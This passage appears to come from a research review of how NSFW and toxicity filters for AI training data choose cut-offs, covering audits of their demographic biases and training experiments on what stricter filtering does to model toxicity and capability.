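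For images, Gadre and colleagues retrained a modified version of LAION's detector on the same data, which raised its accuracy from 96.1% to 97.4%. They chose the cut-off by comparing the retrained detector with SafeSearch, Google's commercial detector, on 40,000 random images. SafeSearch flagged 3.5% of the images as adult. The retrained detector flagged 7.2% at a cut-off of 0.3, 9.1% at 0.2 and 14.4% at 0.1.

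At 0.1, it flagged about four times as many images as Google did (14.4% against 3.5%), so it alone flagged at least 10.9% of the images. The 3.6% that the paper gives as the detector's false positive rate relative to Google therefore can't be a false positive rate in the usual sense.

The paper also lists "true positives" from manual review: two at a cut-off of 0.1, two at 0.2 and three at 0.3. Most likely these were explicit images that Google flagged and the retrained detector missed. If so, tightening the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.1 removed 2,880 more images, one of which was an explicit image that Google had flagged. Others may have been explicit images that Google missed, but the comparison does not count them.

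Together the two filters removed about 19% of the pairs, or more than 3 billion. The team had calculated NSFW scores for every image and caption but deleted the scores before release, so users cannot see how close the surviving pairs came to the 0.1 cut-off. The release does include CLIP embeddings, and users could run an image detector on those again.

*Who's in and who's out?* independently checks the captions that survived filtering. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs whose websites could be categorised, it found 4,104 from sites categorised as NSFW, which included violence and extremism as well as pornography. The captions of those pairs were read, and 211 were judged sexually explicit. From this the paper estimates that the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million such captions. (A 95% interval for a count of 211 would be somewhat wider, about 5.8 to 7.7 million.)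 The true number is probably higher, since the paper considered only English captions from NSFW-categorised sites.

These leftovers amount to about 0.05% of the pool. Detoxify's score for sexually explicit language alone had flagged 1% of captions at the chosen cut-off, so the filter may well have removed most of the captions it was meant to catch. It is harder to establish how many harmless captions it removed, because DataComp did not publish the deleted pairs.

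### DiffusionDB's hand labels

Measuring precision and recall on a dataset requires hand labels from that dataset. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022), in *DIFFUSIONDB*, collected such labels for a dataset of 14 million images that people generated with Stable Diffusion on its official chat server, and the 1.8 million prompts they typed. They published a raw NSFW score for each image and each prompt and told researchers to choose their own cut-offs.

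The image scores come from the EfficientNet classifier that LAION built before the punsafe detector. Wang and colleagues added up its probabilities for the three unsafe categories. For prompts, they took the higher of Detoxify's scores for toxicity and for sexually explicit language. They labelled 5,000 images and 2,000 prompts by hand, choosing equal numbers from above and below a cut-off of 0.5.

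| | Precision | Recall in the sample | Recall adjusted to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 31.5% | 97.2% | 30.4% |
| Prompts | 36.0% | 95.7% | 66.6% |

The two recall columns differ because half of the sample was flagged but very little of the dataset was. The figures imply that the annotators found about 790 NSFW images among the 2,500 flagged ones and about 23 among the 2,500 unflagged ones. In the dataset, unflagged images outnumber flagged ones by about 80 to 1, so each of the 23 misses must count about 80 times as much as a flagged image. Together the misses are then equivalent to about 1,800 images, and 790 is only 30% of the combined total. Because this estimate depends on only 23 images, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%.

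Even 40% would be far below the 96% of NSFW images that the same classifier caught in LAION's own test. One possible reason is that generated pictures may look different from the web images the classifier was trained on. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter had also blurred the images it recognised as NSFW, so the remaining ones were probably harder to detect. For prompts, Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed cut-off may have lowered recall, and that their annotators may have defined NSFW differently from the detector's developers.

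Filtering DiffusionDB's images at a cut-off of 0.5 would remove about two harmless images for every NSFW one and still leave most of the NSFW images in the dataset. Users can choose a stricter cut-off from the raw scores, but Wang and colleagues report precision and recall only at 0.5, so users would have to label more images to find out how well 0.3 works.

### Whose harmless images the detectors flag

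A detector's error rate can be low overall but high for particular groups of people. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested for this in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, a peer-reviewed study. They ran three detectors on photographs they treated as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive. About 11,100 photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which was gathered automatically from the web, and about 11,600 from MSCOCO, another widely used image collection. Earlier annotators had recorded the perceived gender of the people in the photographs.

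One of the three detectors was LAION's own, which produces punsafe. Another was the safety checker distributed with Stable Diffusion, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with 17 undisclosed concepts. The third, NSFW-CNN, had been used to filter RedCaps, another image-text dataset. The team used a cut-off of 0.7 for LAION's detector and NSFW-CNN.

| False positive rate | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
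|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

In GCC, LAION's detector wrongly flagged nearly one in five images of women, 28 times the rate for men. At LAION's own stricter cut-offs, 0.5 and 0.45, the rate for women would be at least as high.

The same detector made one mistake on 11,685 pictures without people. Its errors are concentrated in images that show people, and most web images show no faces, as Gadre and colleagues found in DataComp's pool. This helps to explain how the detector can flag only about 3% of LAION-5B and still work badly for some groups.

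Women in web images may more often wear swimwear or pose suggestively, which could explain part of the gap. The study did not compare men and women in similar clothing. Leu and colleagues acknowledge that some flagged images had a more sexual tone, though most flagged women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. In MSCOCO the gap was smaller but still more than sixfold.

The team found better evidence of bias in the detector by masking random parts of an image and recording how the score changed. LAION's detector relied mainly on faces. In one picture, it responded to a woman's face although the man next to her was showing far more skin. The few men the detectors flagged often had features that people associate with femininity.

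Filtering with such a detector worsens an existing imbalance between images of men and women. The GCC sample held 7,069 images of men and 4,037 of women, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. Dropping every image that LAION's detector flagged would raise the ratio to about 2.1 to 1.

The study also found differences by age and skin tone. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of GCC images of people aged about 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for adults aged 30 to 64, 1.2% for children and none for people over 65. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged children most often, at 9.1%, and many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. All three detectors flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. On GCC, LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of images of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of images of darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues advise caution about this result because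 their sample had about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people.

They did not measure how many NSFW images each detector missed, because they had no reliable labelled collection and saw ethical problems in downloading one. NSFW-CNN's low rates may therefore mean that it is a better detector, or only that it flags fewer images of every kind. They also did not vary the cut-offs. A looser cut-off would wrongly flag fewer women, but it would also miss an unknown number of additional NSFW images.

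Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three NSFW detectors on artistic nudes. They found biases by gender and artistic style, as well as technical limitations, particularly when a detector used only the image.

These errors can carry over into research that treats the tags as accurate. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined about 40,000 images from CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and their output. The site's mix of automatic detectors and manual review had rated 85% of the images of women and 74% of those of men as NSFW. The study cites Leu and colleagues as a reason for caution about that gap. Some of the gap may come from the detectors, but the ratings alone cannot show how much.

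## Audits of text filters: whose writing the default cut-offs remove

Text filters also remove some people's writing more often than others', and the best-known case used a word list instead of a detector. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of English web pages that developers have used to train language models such as T5. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

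Because a word list gives no score, it treats a pornographic page the same as a medical article that uses the word "sex" once, and there is no cut-off to loosen.

### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest. A long page has more chances to include a listed word, so the list is more likely to remove long documents, whatever their subject.

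The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms the team checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The team also read a small sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage.

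The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the model infers dialect from vocabulary. If it relies partly on swear words, it will tend to assign pages with listed words to the dialects whose tweets contain more of them. That probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference, but nobody has checked the dialect labels by hand.

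Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web data at all. They also published a version of C4 made without the word-list filter, so C4's users, unlike DataComp's, can recover the pages the filter removed.

### What developers disclose about their filters

It is hard to find out whether later filters do better. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports, most of which describe language models rather than datasets. It grouped the reported methods of keeping harmful text out of the training data into eight strategies. Four entries in its table use a toxicity classifier: Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning, and OLMo with its dataset Dolma. For ten others, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the survey found no mention of a strategy.

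The survey doesn't count how often developers state a cut-off or give a reason for it. They probably do so rarely, because many reports disclose much less than that. Gemma's report, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming them. Stranisci and Hardmeier had to choose a cut-off for two detectors in their own experiment. They used 0.8 and justified it as in line with previous research.

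For that experiment, they drew five samples of about 103,000 pages each from Common Crawl, found the named people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They then counted how many mentions each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" here covers both people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
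|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (a list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, at 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, at 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

C4's list removed almost twice as many mentions of women as of men, in proportion, and Dolma's classifier two to three times as many. Perspective, a Google detector that shuts down at the end of 2026, showed almost no gap, but at 0.8 it flagged only 459 sentences. (Two further filters selected pages by quality rather than toxicity. They removed far more text, and more mentions of men than of women.)

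Part of the gap comes from the filters working as intended. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, although it was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer who wants no sexual text may accept these removals, but they still leave fewer women in the dataset, as Stranisci and Hardmeier point out.

### Four filters at their default settings

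In June 2026 Stranisci published a second audit with other colleagues. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, took 102,727 pages from the same Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mention gender or regional origin, either directly or through a named person. They ran four filters on these sentences:

- C4's word list, which mostly contains sexual terms.
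- Hatebase, the list of slurs.
- Dolma's classifier, a small model trained on rated comments.
- HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse.

The two word lists give only a yes-or-no result. Dolma's classifier and HateBERT produce scores, and the team applied the default cut-off released with each model. The audit therefore shows what developers get if they use the filters without changing their settings.

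| Sentences mentioning | C4's word list | Hatebase | Dolma's classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are far too high to describe the web as a whole. According to Stranisci and colleagues, they calculated them only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. (That can't be quite right, because the four rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%. Some unflagged sentences must be in the sample too.)

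Rates from a sample like this are hard to compare between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C4's list flags 10 of every 1,000 sentences about men and the same share of sentences about women, while Dolma's classifier flags 10 other sentences about men but only 2 others about women. Among sentences flagged by either filter, the list's rate is then 50% for men (10 of 20) and 83% for women (10 of 12), even though it flags the same share of all sentences about each group.

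The earlier experiment independently supports the finding about women. It counted removals among all mentions of named people and found a similar gap. The findings about transgender people and Central America have no such check. The 99.3% rate looks odd and may come from repetitive text, such as listings on pornographic sites that name a nationality, but the audit doesn't break the sentences down by source.

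Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters flag mentions of marginalised groups too often. Their numbers support this for C4's word list but not for the other three. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase both flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. The audit also covered three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. All three flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people.

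Both 2026 audits count mentions of groups, not writing by members of those groups. A news story about a transgender politician, for example, may have a cisgender author. Of the audits discussed here, only the dialect test on C4 comes close to measuring whose writing a filter removes.

### What yes-or-no verdicts hide

The systems often disagreed. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. C4's word list reached about 0.5 with two of the guardrails and 0.25 with the third. The other three filters agreed only weakly with each guardrail.

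HateBERT's default cut-off alone makes agreement with C4's list almost impossible. At that cut-off, HateBERT flagged about 0.1% of sentences, while the list flagged about half. Even if the list had also flagged every sentence HateBERT did, kappa could not exceed about 0.002. HateBERT may rank these sentences sensibly but have a cut-off that is much too loose for web text, or it may not recognise harmful web text at all. These problems call for different remedies, and the scores could show which explanation is right. The team mentions preparing Dolma's scores for "confidence-based analyses" but reports no results from any, so on this point the audit offers only the verdicts.

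The team also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences, considering the possible harm of keeping each one and of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. One sentence that only Dolma's classifier flagged described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The other 11.5% is not an estimate of the filters' precision on the web, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed.

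### Three ways to remove the wrong text

A filter can remove harmless text for three reasons. The detector may rank texts badly, giving a health article a higher score than a threat. It may rank them well but use a cut-off that is too low. Or people may disagree about which texts are toxic, so that some consider a removal a mistake and others consider it correct.

Publishing raw scores lets dataset users correct a badly placed cut-off, but not a bad ranking. If a health article scores higher than a threat, any cut-off that removes the threat also removes the article. Raw scores can help people spot bad rankings by looking for harmless texts near the top of the scale, but fixing the ranking requires a different detector.

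Comparing what two detectors flag shows roughly whether they disagree because of their cut-offs or because they rank texts differently. If only their cut-offs differed, the detector that flags more texts would flag everything the other does. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, profanity-check flagged 90% of the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged, so those two differed mostly in strictness. Profanity-check and Dolma's classifier flagged similar numbers of sentences, 2,155 and 2,649, but had only about 950 in common. Changing the cut-offs could not make those two agree, because they rank the sentences differently.

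This comparison can't say which detector is right. That requires human labels.

### Matching the cut-off to human judgements

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses 1.25 million comments from news sites, each rated by several people. It counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. The study runs seven classifiers on the comments twice, first at their usual cut-offs and then at cut-offs that make each one flag 7.6% of the comments.

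Suppose people called two of ten comments toxic, and a detector scores those two 0.95 and 0.80. Three harmless comments score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and the other five score below 0.5. At a usual cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags five comments, three of them harmless. The procedure raises the cut-off to match the human share, so the detector flags only the top two comments, at 0.95 and 0.90. It then flags one harmless comment and misses the toxic one at 0.80.

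At the matched cut-off, a detector flags exactly as many comments as people called toxic, so it misses one toxic comment for every harmless comment it flags. Any remaining error therefore means that a harmless comment scored at least as high as a toxic one. In the example, the harmless comment scored 0.90 and the toxic one 0.80, so no cut-off can keep the first while removing the second.

Four of the seven classifiers show the range of results. The precision figures are calculated from the error rates Yue reports. Precision and recall are equal at the matched cut-off, so one number gives both.

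| Classifier | Flagged at usual cut-off | Precision there | Recall there | Both, at matched cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 3.8% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| IMSYPP | 37.3% | 18% | 88% | 45% |
| CardiffNLP (offensive language) | 15.5% | 38% | 77% | 56% |
| Dynabench (hate speech) | 6.6% | 18% | 16% | 18% |

IMSYPP is the clearest case of a misplaced cut-off. By default, it assigns each comment its most probable class, which flags more than a third of all comments. Filtering a dataset this way would remove more than four harmless comments for each toxic one. At the looser matched cut-off, it would remove little more than one harmless comment for each toxic one.

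Detoxify's matched cut-off, by contrast, is stricter than its usual one in this study, because the usual cut-off of 0.6 let through almost two thirds of the toxic comments. A single cut-off, such as 0.5, would not have worked for both filters.

The results for Dynabench's model barely change, because its usual cut-off already flagged about the right number of comments, though mostly the wrong ones. Its developers built it to find hate speech, and most rude comments are not hateful, so a difference in definitions may partly explain its failure here.

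### Which conclusions change

Yue was mainly interested in claims about online conversation, such as the claim that toxicity rises as more people comment on an article. These claims test a cut-off well because whether they appear true depends on which comments a detector flags as well as how many.

Larger comment sections had a higher share of toxic comments under both Detoxify and IMSYPP, but the size of the effect depended on the detectors' cut-offs. At the usual cut-offs, each doubling in a section's size came with a rise in the toxic share of 0.15 percentage points using Detoxify and 1.58 using IMSYPP. Matching the cut-offs removed nearly all of this difference, with rises of 0.32 and 0.34 points, compared with 0.32 using human labels.

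The same pattern appeared, though less clearly, for the claim that toxic comments attract toxic replies. Under the human labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. The ratio was 3.44 with Detoxify and 1.72 with IMSYPP. After matching, the ratios were 2.70 and 2.47, respectively.

Other conclusions stayed wrong even at the matched cut-off. According to the human labels, toxicity falls slightly as a thread gets deeper, by 0.12 points per level of reply. IMSYPP's labels showed a fall of 0.81 points at its usual cut-off and 0.50 at the matched one. The study also compared the toxicity of comments on pairs of news sites. The human labels clearly separated the two sites in 74 pairs, and Dynabench's model, at the matched cut-off, reversed the order in 19 of them. A dataset builder who used it to choose between sites would often keep the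 more toxic one.

### The word "you"

Large language models made a more specific ranking error, overrating the toxicity of comments that contain the word "you". Yue asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to rate each comment. It rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that people had judged harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

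Haiku's default output also shows how tags limit the choice of cut-off. It labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Counting only "very toxic" flagged 0.9% of comments, and counting "toxic" as well flagged 22%. No cut-off could match the 7.6% that humans flagged, so Yue had to ask Haiku for a rating from 0 to 100 instead.

The finer scale reduced the error but did not remove it. Because people say "you" more often in replies, Haiku's original answers made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 points per level of reply. With ratings and a matched cut-off, on a 5% sample of the articles, toxicity still appeared to rise by 0.23 points per level, while the human labels showed a fall of 0.16. The distortion remained when Yue tried flagging anywhere from 2% to 30% of comments. Telling Haiku that addressing someone as "you" is not in itself toxic made the distortion slightly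 worse.

All seven language models in the study had this bias at the matched cut-off. Each was between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment that contained at least four second-person words as one that contained none. Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, but it flagged so few harmless comments that the effect on its conclusions was small. Yue studied measurement, not the filtering of training data, but a publisher that used such a model as a filter would remove too much ordinary conversation, because 61% of the harmless comments six or more replies deep contain a second-person word, compared with 23% of those that start a thread. If the publisher released the model's scores, others could discover this bias, as Yue did, but they could not correct it by choosing another cut-off.

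### When people disagree about what is toxic

Comparing a detector with human labels at a matched cut-off treats the labels as correct, but they are less reliable than that implies. A randomly chosen rater caught only about 60% of the comments that most of the other raters called toxic. That rater's agreement with the others, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43, compared with 0.50 between Detoxify at its matched cut-off and the majority. Some of a detector's apparent ranking errors therefore reflect disagreement among people.

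The share of comments rated toxic also depends on what the raters see. The original raters read each comment by itself. For about 9,900 of the replies, other researchers had asked new raters to judge each reply alongside the comment it answered. The original raters had called 7.2% of these replies toxic, and the new raters called 1.2% toxic. If the cut-off were matched to the new ratings, the same detector would flag a sixth as many of these replies.

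Raw scores help people who disagree only about where to set the cut-off, like the children's-story and stock-photo developers, but not people who would rank the texts differently from the scores.

The two students in Stranisci and colleagues' audit marked 41 sentences about sex work for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible. They marked a sentence advertising webcam performers for removal and one advertising call girls in Hyderabad for keeping. The two adverts are so alike that a single toxicity score would probably rate them about the same. A developer who wants to keep one kind and drop the other needs a separate score for whatever distinguishes them. This is a reason to publish several kinds of score, as Birhane and colleagues proposed, rather than just a more precise version of one.

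## Training experiments with text: what changes when the toxicity cut-off moves

To learn how a toxicity cut-off affects a model's behaviour, a team has to train the same model from scratch several times on data filtered at different cut-offs. Knowing which texts each cut-off removes is not enough to predict the effect. These experiments are expensive, and few teams have run them. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough one in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

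### One model, five cut-offs

The study covers pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training), changing one thing about the data each time. For the toxicity tests, they used a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code.

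The researchers scored every document with Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, and removed those above a cut-off of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Perspective's documentation recommends cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, so the experiment covers that range. For C4, they also tried an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

Each model then took up to three tests:

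- **Generating toxic text.** The model continued each prompt many times, and a continuation counted as toxic if Perspective scored it 0.5 or higher.
- **Recognising toxic text.** The team fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. Here the examples were texts that came with labels for offensive or hateful content. The test measured how well the model then told toxic texts from harmless ones.
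- **Answering questions.** The team fine-tuned the C4 models on one set of questions and tested them on about 30 sets, covering subjects from biomedicine to common sense.

The results for C4 are percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered text:

| Filter | Text kept | Generating toxic text | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
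| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The Pile shows the same pattern with smaller effects:

| Filter | Text kept | Generating toxic text | Recognising toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 99% | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Above 0.9 | 97% | −9.2 | −0.9 |
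| Above 0.7 | 91% | −18.1 | −1.0 |
| Above 0.5 | 81% | −26.7 | −1.6 |
| Above 0.3 | 60% | −31.1 | −2.7 |

Stricter filtering made the models less likely to generate toxic text but worse at identifying it. Filtering C4 at a toxicity cut-off of 0.3 reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 42% to 20% for harmless prompts and from 85% to 55% for toxic ones.

Both effects probably have the same cause. A model learns to imitate its data, so one trained on few insults will rarely produce one. It also has less chance to learn what insults look like in context. Fine-tuning every model on the same labelled examples did not make up for this. Detection worsened most on DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool detectors. In its fourth round, the chance that the model rated a toxic text above a harmless one fell from 84% to 76%. On Social Bias Frames, which tests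 for offensive stereotypes, it fell only from 91% to 89%.

A developer of a children's story generator would therefore want a cut-off of 0.3 or stricter. A developer of a moderation tool would do better to keep all the toxic text, and best to use the inverse filter, which improved recognition on every test set. The model trained with that filter also generated more toxic text, but this does no harm in a tool that only labels other people's writing. The inverse filter requires the raw scores, because a tag made at 0.5 does not identify the least toxic documents.

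Developers who want a model to generate less toxic text but still recognize toxicity can use the tables to look for a compromise. On C4, the 0.5 cut-off achieves two thirds of the 0.3 cut-off's reduction in toxic generation, with about a third of the loss in recognition. On the Pile, it achieves 86% of the reduction with about 60% of the loss.

### Why question answering suffers

Longpre and colleagues note that models trained on filtered data may answer questions worse because they had less data, but their other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A filter for writing quality that kept only 46% of C4 improved question answering by 0.7%. The inverse toxicity filter also improved question answering, while the 0.9 toxicity cut-off made it slightly worse despite removing less of C4.

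The content of the removed documents must matter too. Highly toxic documents in C4 were on average 2.5 times as long as the rest, and they tended to score well for quality. In the Pile, books stood out for profanity and sexual content as well as for quality, so a strict toxicity filter probably removes a good deal of well-written fiction.

C4's word list was a less efficient filter than Perspective, the toxicity detector. The word list removed 21% of C4 and cut toxic generation by 26%, while Perspective with a 0.7 cut-off removed only 14% and cut toxic generation by 24%. But the comparison favoured Perspective, because it was also used to score the output.

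### When the same detector filters and judges

If Perspective overrates the toxicity of harmless sentences that contain the word "gay", the filter removes many of them and the model learns to write fewer. Perspective's toxicity scores for the model's output then fall, although the model is no less abusive. Any abuse that Perspective misses stays in the training data and is also missed in the output. The tests of recognition and question answering avoid this problem because their correct answers don't come from Perspective.

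The effects in those tests are small, and the team trained only one model for each setting. The paper gives results for unfiltered C4 in two places, and on one recognition test they differ by 1.9 points, more than most of the changes in the tables. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because recognition got worse on both collections with every step to a stricter cut-off.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, and used human raters to check the automatic scores. They also filtered with Perspective, but at much stricter cut-offs.

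| Cut-off | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Loss on harmless text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

"Toxic output" is again the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. "Loss" measures how badly the model predicts a text, so lower is better. Texts count as harmless here if they scored below 0.1, and as toxic if they scored 0.5 or more.

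Filtering at a toxicity cut-off of 0.2 or 0.1 hardly affected how well the model predicted harmless text. Tightening the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05 removed more than half of the remaining documents, and the model then predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. In return, toxic output fell from 56% to 41% for toxic prompts, but only from 20% to 17% for harmless ones.

A cut-off from one study would not have the same effect in the other. Welbl and colleagues kept 57% of C4's documents at 0.1, and Longpre and colleagues kept 61% of its text at 0.3. The resulting models were almost equally toxic, at 56% and 55% for toxic prompts and 20% each for harmless ones. The cut-offs differ partly because Welbl and colleagues used the version of C4 from which the word list had already removed many pages. The two teams may also have scored long documents differently. A developer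 who copies a cut-off from a paper without checking how scores are distributed in the new dataset could remove far more or far less text than intended.

### What the raters found

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. The human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so filtering made the models less toxic.

However, the scores became a poor guide to the remaining toxicity. As the measures against toxicity became stronger, people judged a smaller share of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be toxic. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were false positives. The lower base rate of toxic text helps explain this. The mistakes also followed a pattern, with the word "gay" appearing in 30% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model filtered at 0.05.

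When the team used tweets to prompt the model trained on data filtered at 0.05, Perspective classified output as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. But human raters, who judged 100 samples for each dialect, found no clear difference.

Filtering had unequal effects on what the model learned. Stranisci and Hardmeier showed that harm filters make women rarer in training data, and Welbl and colleagues tested how filtering affects a model. Before filtering, their model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well. Afterwards it predicted both less well, and its predictions worsened more for sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model best predicted texts about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened its predictions most for these texts. The model already predicted tweets in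 African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

Welbl and colleagues also tested screening the output of a model trained on unfiltered data. The model generated up to four continuations for each prompt, and a separate detector picked one with a low toxicity score. This reduced toxic output to 31% for toxic prompts and 5% for harmless ones, lower than with the strictest training filter. Developers who control how people use their model may therefore have little need for a very strict cut-off, but those who release a model for others to run can't rely on screening, because users can leave it out.

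### Adding toxic text on purpose

Both studies measured toxic output straight after pretraining. Developers now usually add a long second stage, post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the pretraining filter is one safeguard among several. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes how the team removed NSFW content from the pretraining data, then trained a separate safety model and merged its behaviour into the final model. Its account of the filtering gives no cut-off.

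This raises the possibility that a strict filter makes the second stage harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with Olmo-1B, a small open language model. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice and then tried several ways of making it less toxic:

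- **Prompting** asks the model to be respectful.
- **Steering** shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on example answers.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

The table gives Perspective's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

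| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was about 50% more toxic than the one trained without it. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the other model. With steering, the benefit was largest at around 10% 4chan text and then shrank, but the models with more 4chan text were still less toxic than the one with none.

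Li and colleagues' explanation is that when a model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with its representations of other things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those too. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity did detect toxicity more accurately when the training data included 4chan posts, but only by about one percentage point on average. Strong steering also damaged the model trained with 4chan posts more than the clean one. The first model's loss on ordinary text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88.

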